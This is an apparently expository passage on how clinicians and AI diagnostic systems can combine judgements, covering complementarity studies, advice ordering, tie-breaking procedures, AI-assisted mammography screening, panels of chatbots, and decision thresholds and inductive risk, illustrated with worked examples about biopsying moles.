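Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, study yes-or-no questions where the final decision keeps any answer the person and the system agree on. They prove that the combination is more accurate than either alone exactly when two conditions hold. When the person and the system disagree, the final decision must be right in more than half of the cases where it follows the person, and in more than half of those where it follows the system. If the system is more accurate than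 the person, the first condition guarantees the second, so researchers only need to check whether people's overrides are usually right.

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven sets of data in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer, real or simulated, and then made a final decision. The last column below, calculated from their counts, is the share of cases in which clinicians were right among those where they kept their own answer against the system's:

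| Diagnosis | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions (MRI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heartbeat patterns (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation (capsule endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
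| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

Complementarity occurred in the last three, the same three where the clinicians started out more accurate than the system. This matches what Vaccaro and colleagues found.

Campagner and colleagues' counts for the other four sets of data suggest that clinicians lost accuracy mostly by being too reluctant to change their minds, not by deferring too much to the system. They kept their answer about two thirds of the time when they were wrong and the system was right, and about 86% of the time when they were right and the system was wrong. The paper instead describes these four as a "dominance trap", in which a strong system discourages people from correcting it.

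### What complementarity can tell a user

Nobody can tell during a consultation whether the doctor and her software are achieving complementarity, because that requires the true diagnoses for a whole set of cases. If she had the true diagnosis of this mole, she wouldn't need the software. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) therefore argue for treating complementarity as evidence that a particular procedure, in which certain people use a certain system in a certain way, is reliable, rather than as a guide to individual decisions. It becomes one more of the reliability indicators that computational reliabilism uses to justify belief in a computer's output.

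On this view, complementarity matters most to people who receive the joint verdict, such as patients. If doctors using the software this way have repeatedly done better than either doctors or the software alone, a patient has some reason to believe what his doctor tells him after she has used it. The doctor has a reason to keep following the procedure, but she still needs to judge how likely a particular output is to be right.

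Complementarity is also weak evidence by itself. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, it is a relative measure, so a doctor who is right 55% of the time and a program that is right 56% of the time would achieve it if together they were right 58% of the time. An average gain can hide worse results for some groups of patients, and it may disappear after the software changes. It may also take more effort than it is worth. If a doctor has to spend ten extra minutes on each mole to gain half a percentage point of accuracy, she might do more good by using that time to see more patients.

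### Seeing the advice first or judging first

The simplest way to combine judgements is to show the doctor the output while she examines the mole. This is quick, but her opinion is no longer independent. If she sees "malignant" and then notices an irregular border, she can't easily tell whether she would have noticed it anyway, so her agreement with the software adds little evidence. She is also more prone to automation bias when she hasn't formed her own opinion first.

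A clinician who writes down her diagnosis before seeing the system's advice can properly calculate how much their agreement should count. But she may then be reluctant to change her answer. The clinicians in the seven datasets that Campagner and colleagues studied all judged first, and in four of the datasets that reluctance seems to have led to mistakes. Nobody in those studies saw the advice first, however, so we can't use them to compare the two orders.

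In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. In one version of the experiment, they gave an assessment without the system's predictions and then another with them. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that this order affected the quality of the diagnoses.

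The system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the system's, but didn't improve their average performance. The predictions helped when the radiologists had been unsure, or when the system was confident that a condition was absent. They made performance worse when the system was unsure, or when the radiologists had been confident that a condition was absent. These effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, which the system never received, brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the right answer.

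Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to correlation neglect. The radiologists treated the system's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray, and so they sometimes ended up further from the truth. They also gave the system's predictions too little weight, but that mistake alone would only have reduced the benefit, because a person who moves too little towards good advice still ends up closer to the truth. An ideal combination of the two readings would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

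The standard for a correct answer in this experiment was the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. The system was a classifier that its developers described in 2019. A newer one would probably be more accurate, but greater accuracy alone wouldn't stop radiologists from double-counting. The radiologists had already read an explanation of how the system worked and seen 50 examples of its output, so a short introduction evidently isn't enough to prevent double-counting.

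### Asking a second person when they disagree

Another procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, keeps the doctor's judgement independent and doesn't ask her to reconsider it. A person and an AI system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the system's answer, breaks the tie.

With the figures from the start of this section, and a second doctor who is also right 80% of the time and makes independent errors, the tree would be right in:

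72% (both right) + 26% (they disagree) × 80% (second doctor right) = 92.8% of cases

That is better than the software's 90%. But the software is right in 69% of the disagreements, so the second doctor has to be right in more than 69% of them to do better. Disagreements are probably harder than average, so a doctor who is right 80% of the time overall may not reach that rate.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this procedure with ordinary advice on ten datasets containing over 41,000 human judgements. Two datasets were about skin lesions, and others covered colonoscopy, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. The procedure was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and about 4.5 on average. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons where the system explained its advice. The exceptions included three comparisons on fake hotel reviews, where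 unaided people did hardly better than chance and so made poor tie-breakers.

The difference came from how each procedure handled disagreements:

| | System right (21% of cases) | System wrong (13% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person given advice ends up right | 34% | 80% |
| Tie-breaker is right | 71% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their original answer, whether the system was right or wrong. The tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the system more often. This made them more accurate, because the system was right in most disagreements. Of the 34 disagreements in 100 cases, the advised person would settle about 18 correctly and the tie-breaker about 21.

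Always following the system would also have settled 21 of them correctly. On these averages, the tree is clearly better than giving people advice, but not clearly better than letting the system decide. This varied between tasks. Berger and colleagues built the trees from judgements people had already made separately, and a real tie-breaker who knows that every case she sees is disputed might judge differently.

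Kempt and Nagel had already proposed something similar on ethical grounds. In *Responsibility, Second Opinions and Peer-Disagreement* (2022), they ask when a physician may use an AI system in place of a colleague's second opinion. Their "rule of disagreement" lets the physician proceed if the system confirms her diagnosis and requires a second human opinion if it doesn't. This saves colleagues' time in most cases and leaves people responsible for resolving disagreements.

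Both procedures depend on the physician and the system making fairly independent errors, because nobody reviews a mistake they share. In the example above, two shared mistakes would go through in every 100 cases if the errors were independent, and five if the physician shared half of the system's mistakes. The rule would also lose much of its value if the physician saw the system's output before making her diagnosis.

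The main drawback of a tie-breaker is the time it takes. Berger and colleagues found that the person and the system disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. In the example above, a family doctor who sent every disputed mole to a dermatologist would refer about a quarter of the moles she sees. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the tie-breaking role to the most skilled people, who would then see only the disputed cases. Less accurate judges gained most from such a partner. The worst third were about 17 percentage points more accurate when a high performer broke their ties with the system than when they received the system's advice.

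### Deciding in advance who judges which cases

A hospital can also set a rule that assigns each case to a person or to the system before anyone makes a diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which assignments would have worked best for their X-rays, taking into account the cost of radiologists' time. Most cases should have gone either to the system alone or to a radiologist who didn't see its predictions. Few should have gone to a radiologist who saw them, although this would change if radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly.

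A rule like this needs a way to identify the cases where people have something to add. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, by Alur, Raghavan and Shah, describes one candidate, a method that finds groups of patients whom the available algorithms can't tell apart but experts may be able to. Researchers have tested little of this in practice. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed divided a task between people and AI in advance. The average gain was 0.22, but with so few studies it could easily have been due to chance.

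The strongest evidence for assigning cases by rule comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to Sweden's standard procedure, in which two radiologists normally read each mammogram, or to one with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

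| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The difference in the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings could have been due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI procedure was not substantially worse in this respect. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the procedure also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

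This evidence is unusually good because researchers followed the women for two years, which gave cancers missed at screening time to come to light. However, the trial doesn't show complementarity, since no group of women had their mammograms read by the software alone. It also can't show whether the benefit came from the risk scores or from the marks on the images. It may matter that the software directed the radiologists' attention to the mammograms that most needed it, as well as giving advice. When a mammogram is assigned to two radiologists, the second still reads it even if the first gives too little weight to its risk score.

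### Asking several AI systems

Someone without a dermatologist to consult may ask several chatbots instead. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, seems to support this. If advisers are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of advisers grows.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that the majority of 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, will be right about 94% of the time. But a user who has seen the votes knows more than that average. Each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 7/3, and each vote against it divides them by the same amount. If the advisers split 8–6, six votes on each side cancel and two remain:

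(7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9, which is a probability of about 84%

Fourteen advisers who split 8–6 therefore provide exactly as much evidence as two who agree. If the split were 11–3, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

Some disagreement is normal in a large panel. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, at least two will be on each side in about 95% of cases. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, this will still happen in about 61% of cases, although the majority will almost never be wrong. The size of the majority is therefore a better guide for the user than whether anyone dissents.

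Real AI systems fall short of these figures because they share training data and are trained on one another's outputs, so they make some of the same errors. If a widely copied medical website gives the wrong dose of a drug, most of a panel may repeat it. Sasahara and colleagues warn that panels can then be unanimous but wrong much more often than the theorem implies. If errors were independent, all 14 advisers would be wrong together on about one question in 20 million.

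Differences in question difficulty have a similar effect even if the systems have nothing else in common. Suppose that each of the 14 advisers is right 89% of the time on easy questions and 51% on hard ones, and that half the questions are hard. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but the majority will be right on nearly all the easy questions and only about 53% of the hard ones, which is about 76% overall instead of 94%. A user who knows only the average would trust the panel far too much on the hard questions, where she most needs help.

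Asking one chatbot the same question many times can remove random variation in its answers, but it can't correct what the model has got wrong. If a model gives the right answer to a particular question only 30% of the time, the majority of 14 attempts will be wrong about 94% of the time, even if the attempts are independent. The user can't detect the error from the votes, because she would see the same pattern if the model were right 70% of the time.

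## How sure must a user be before acting on a recommendation?

However the doctor combines her own opinion with the software's, she ends up with a probability and still has to decide what to do. A 16% chance of melanoma may be a good reason to cut out a mole, even though a 16% chance of rain is no reason to cancel a picnic. How sure she must be before acting depends on how bad it would be to act needlessly and how bad it would be to wrongly do nothing.

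### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the mole is malignant. If the doctor biopsies it, her expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an unneeded biopsy. If she leaves it alone, her expected cost is p times the cost of missing a melanoma. The biopsy is the better choice when the second figure is larger, which happens when:

p > cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

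If missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as an unneeded biopsy, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%.

In the family practice described earlier, a flagged mole had a 16% chance of being malignant. If the doctor biopsies 100 such moles, 84 biopsies will be unneeded. If she biopsies none, she will miss 16 melanomas, which is as bad as 800 unneeded biopsies. She should therefore do the biopsy, but she shouldn't believe that the mole is malignant, because she would be wrong about 84 moles in 100. She can honestly tell the patient that the mole is probably harmless and that she wants to remove it.

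The harm of failing to act is the harm that acting would have prevented. In an example from *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, the harm is 95 for an undetected disease, 15 for a detected and treated one, and 5 for an unneeded intervention. The harm of failing to act is therefore 80 rather than 95, because the patient would have suffered 15 even with treatment. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

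Few people could say exactly how many times worse a missed melanoma is than an unneeded biopsy, but a rough estimate is often enough. When the chance of melanoma is 16%, a biopsy is the better choice if missing a melanoma is more than 5.25 times as bad as an unneeded biopsy (84 ÷ 16), and hardly anyone would dispute that it is.

### What a recommendation assumes

A system that recommends an action must use a threshold, and the user may not share the values behind it. In an invented example, a system predicts that a patient who has had a blood clot has a 15% chance of another within five years. A drug would prevent 80% of such clots but cause serious bleeding in 8% of the people who take it. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of a clot is above 8% ÷ 0.8 = 10%, so the system recommends it.

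*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds the patient's preferences to this calculation by multiplying the harm of treatment by how bad the patient considers it compared with the disease. For a patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a clot, the threshold rises to 20%, so she can accept the 15% prediction and still reasonably refuse the drug.

A chatbot's recommendation may not follow from its own prediction. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small language models decisions with stated costs, such as whether to offer academic support to a student who might drop out. When the models answered without reasoning step by step, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Mentioning the costs also shifted their probabilities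 by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain, although the evidence hadn't changed.

In another test, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in some of the cases with irrelevant text, which made it impossible to calculate a threshold. The models correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. Step-by-step reasoning and extra training both helped, and earlier research found the leading models fairly coherent. A user can avoid the problem by asking for the probability before mentioning what depends on it, and then applying her own costs.

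### Who chose the alert threshold?

A user who knows the probability at which a system raises an alert can work out how its makers weighed failing to act when needed against acting needlessly. If the threshold is t, they treated the first error as (1 − t) ÷ t times as bad as the second. That ratio is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 4 for 20% and 49 for 2%.

The device that Miller and colleagues tested labels a lesion suspicious at a score of 0.5. The score may not be a probability, but if it is, the manufacturer is treating a missed melanoma as no worse than an unneeded biopsy. The test results are a better guide. In the Australian test, nearly a quarter of the lesions below the cut-off were melanomas, so the lack of an alert was no reason for a doctor whose threshold is a 2% chance of melanoma to leave those lesions alone.

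How sure a user must be before acting is a question about what philosophers of science call inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that when errors have foreseeable consequences for people, scientists have to weigh those consequences, so they can't keep ethical values out of their reasoning.

One of her examples is a 1978 study of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause liver tumours in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and got different results each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed so much that they settled the classifications by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless would make dioxins look safer than they are and could lead to weak regulation, while calling them all cancerous would make dioxins look more dangerous than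 they are and impose unnecessary costs on industry.

According to a Stanford University lecture, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Other people could then decide what to do. Douglas answers that the public treats scientists' statements as authoritative, and that scientists make choices, such as how to classify the slides, before anyone else can weigh the risks.

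Jeffrey's proposal suits software well, since a classifier can display a probability instead of "suspicious" and let the doctor apply her own threshold. But Douglas's point about earlier choices still holds. If the pathologists who labelled the training photographs counted borderline moles as melanomas, the classifier will tend to give such moles higher scores than if the pathologists had been stricter.

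Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies the idea of inductive risk to machine learning and argues that developers of programs that predict reoffending have to make trade-offs that reflect values. Suppose a program labels everyone with at least a 20% chance of reoffending "high risk", and judges keep those people in prison longer. That threshold implies that releasing someone who reoffends is four times as bad as detaining someone who wouldn't have. A judge who sees only the label may never learn this, particularly if the program is proprietary, as in the Wisconsin case Biddle examines.

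The right balance between false alarms and missed cases depends on the setting. Douglas, quoted in *Gatekeeping* (2026), points out that emergency rooms accept a great many false alarms to avoid missing heart attacks, while the justice system tries to avoid false positives even though it will then miss some guilty people. A threshold that one institution chose for its own purposes may therefore be wrong for another.

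A user who sees only a label should ask what share of the cases just below the cut-off have the condition. If 5% of moles just below the cut-off are malignant, the manufacturer has treated a missed melanoma as about 19 times as bad as an unneeded biopsy, and a doctor who considers it 50 times as bad should biopsy some moles that the software clears. She can't use the average for all cleared moles, because most of them may be far below the cut-off. She should also ask who chose the cut-off and whether she can change it, though she may not be able to find out. Many guidelines call a five-year risk of another blood clot "high" above 30% and "low" at 3% or less, but Djulbegovic and colleagues say it isn't clear how these limits were calculated.

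Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a proposal to set the threshold for each patient, using a questionnaire about attitudes to risk. A patient who wants to avoid treatment might get a threshold of 90% or higher, while a patient who most fears a missed cancer might get a lower one. But a 90% threshold implies that needless treatment is nine times as bad as failing to treat a real cancer. That could make sense for a dangerous operation on a slow-growing tumour, but hardly for a biopsy. Patients should see what their answers imply before anyone relies on those answers.

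### Do the stakes change what a user knows?

At 16%, nobody would claim to know that the mole is malignant. It is harder to say what a user knows when an output is very likely to be right. In the clinic where 20% of lesions were malignant, 97% of "benign" outputs were right. The remaining chance of melanoma, nearly 3%, is above the doctor's threshold, so if she knows nothing else about the mole, she should biopsy it. If the mole is in fact benign, did she know that before the biopsy?

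Philosophers discuss this question using "bank cases". Hannah can join a long queue on Friday to pay in a cheque, or come back on Saturday. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, and it will in fact be open this Saturday. She seems to know that it will be open if little depends on the cheque, but not if paying it in late would be disastrous, although her evidence is the same in both cases.

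These cases are meant to support pragmatic encroachment, a view Gao surveys in *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment*. On this view, whether someone knows something, or is justified in believing it, can depend partly on practical matters, such as how bad it would be to be wrong. Purists think it depends only on matters that bear on the truth, such as the evidence and the reliability of the method.

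Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argue that purism conflicts with two other plausible claims. One is that people can know something despite a small chance of being wrong. The other is that people may rely on what they know when deciding what to do. Suppose a 97% chance is enough for a medical student to know that a mole is benign when she is only choosing a photograph for a quiz. If purism is true, higher stakes don't change what people know, so a doctor with the same evidence also knows the mole is benign and may rely on that to skip the biopsy. But the doctor shouldn't skip it, so at least one of the three claims must be false, and Fantl and McGrath reject purism.

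A purist can instead reject the claim that knowledge is always enough to act on. The doctor may know that the mole is benign and still biopsy it because of the small chance that she is wrong. "I know it's harmless, but let's cut it out" sounds odd, which favours encroachment. However, the action threshold depends only on probabilities and the consequences of each choice, so she can apply it without deciding whether she knows the mole is benign.

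In Jennifer Nagel's purist explanation of the bank cases, high stakes call for more thorough ways of gathering evidence. A vague memory is enough for a trivial errand, but not when a mistake would be disastrous. Critics reply that practical matters would then still help determine which ways of forming beliefs are rational. Experiments on how ordinary people judge such cases haven't settled the dispute.

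Both sides tell the doctor to biopsy the mole. On the encroachment view, she should also treat the diagnosis as an open question until the pathologist reports. Schmidt and Blatt apply this view to computer outputs and conclude that higher stakes require a more reliable process. A purist can let her believe that the mole is benign, provided she still bases her decision on the 3%.

The dispute matters more when one person forms a belief and another acts on it. Suppose the doctor in the family practice gets a "benign" output, which is right 99.8% of the time there, and writes "benign mole" in the patient's record. She doesn't know that the patient is about to donate a kidney, which could carry an undetected melanoma to the recipient. Jason Stanley holds that high stakes can undermine knowledge even if the person is unaware of them. Many other philosophers think that stakes she couldn't have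 known about don't affect whether her belief was justified. Either way, the record would be more useful to the transplant team if it gave the probability and its source, because the team could then apply its own threshold.

The stakes shouldn't change the probability itself. Some philosophers argue that practical matters can affect which probabilities are rational, but Gao notes the well-known difficulty that someone whose probabilities change with the stakes, without new evidence, may accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money overall. A frightened patient may have good reason to want a biopsy when the probability is 1%, but not to believe that it is 10%.

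### When to look for more evidence

More evidence is worth getting only if it could change what the user does. Suppose the doctor considers asking a dermatologist about the mole with a 16% chance of being malignant. The dermatologist correctly identifies 80% of melanomas and 80% of harmless moles, and her errors are independent of the software's. If she says the mole is harmless, the chance of melanoma falls to between 4% and 5%. That is still above the 2% threshold for a biopsy, so the doctor would do the biopsy whatever she said, and asking her would only delay it.

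A better test could change the decision. Suppose one catches 95% of the melanomas among flagged moles and clears 80% of the harmless ones. For 1,000 moles with a 16% chance of being malignant:

| | Biopsy all of them | Biopsy only if the second test is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed | 0 | 8 |
| Unneeded biopsies | 840 | 168 |
| Total cost, in unneeded biopsies | 840 | 568 |

The test saves the equivalent of 272 unneeded biopsies, or about 0.27 per mole, so it is worth using if its own burden, including the delay and any discomfort, is less than that of 0.27 unneeded biopsies. If the patient considers missing a melanoma more than 84 times as bad as an unneeded biopsy, the eight missed melanomas outweigh the 672 biopsies avoided, and the doctor should go straight to the biopsy.

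*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) turns this reasoning into two thresholds for the chance of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one she should treat without testing. If this second test is a tenth as bad as an unneeded biopsy, the thresholds are about 0.6% and 21%. A mole the software clears in the family practice has a chance of about 0.2%, so it needs nothing more. One it flags there, at 16%, should have the second test, and one it flags in the clinic, at 69%, should go straight to biopsy.

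A test may not be worth doing if the result takes too long. If waiting made the test half as bad as an unneeded biopsy, it would then be worth using only when the chance of cancer was between about 1.5% and 9%. The mole has a 16% chance of being cancerous, so the doctor should biopsy it immediately. With sepsis, where hours matter, a doctor may reasonably start treatment on much weaker evidence than she would accept if she had a week to decide.

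Sometimes the user has only a range of probabilities and can't get more evidence. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points to research in econometrics and decision theory on how to decide in this situation, which economists call partial identification. One well-known rule, minimax regret, is to work out the most by which each option could turn out worse than the alternative, then choose the option for which that amount is smallest.

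Suppose the chance of melanoma after a "benign" output is between 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 100, and missing a melanoma is 200 times as bad as a wasted referral. Referring is then the better choice if the chance is above about 0.5%, which is inside the range. If the chance is 1 in 100, not referring is worse than referring by about 1.0 wasted referrals. If it is 1 in 1,300, referring is worse by about 0.85. A doctor who wants to limit how much worse her choice could be than the alternative should therefore refer the patient, although she can be almost certain that the mole is harmless.
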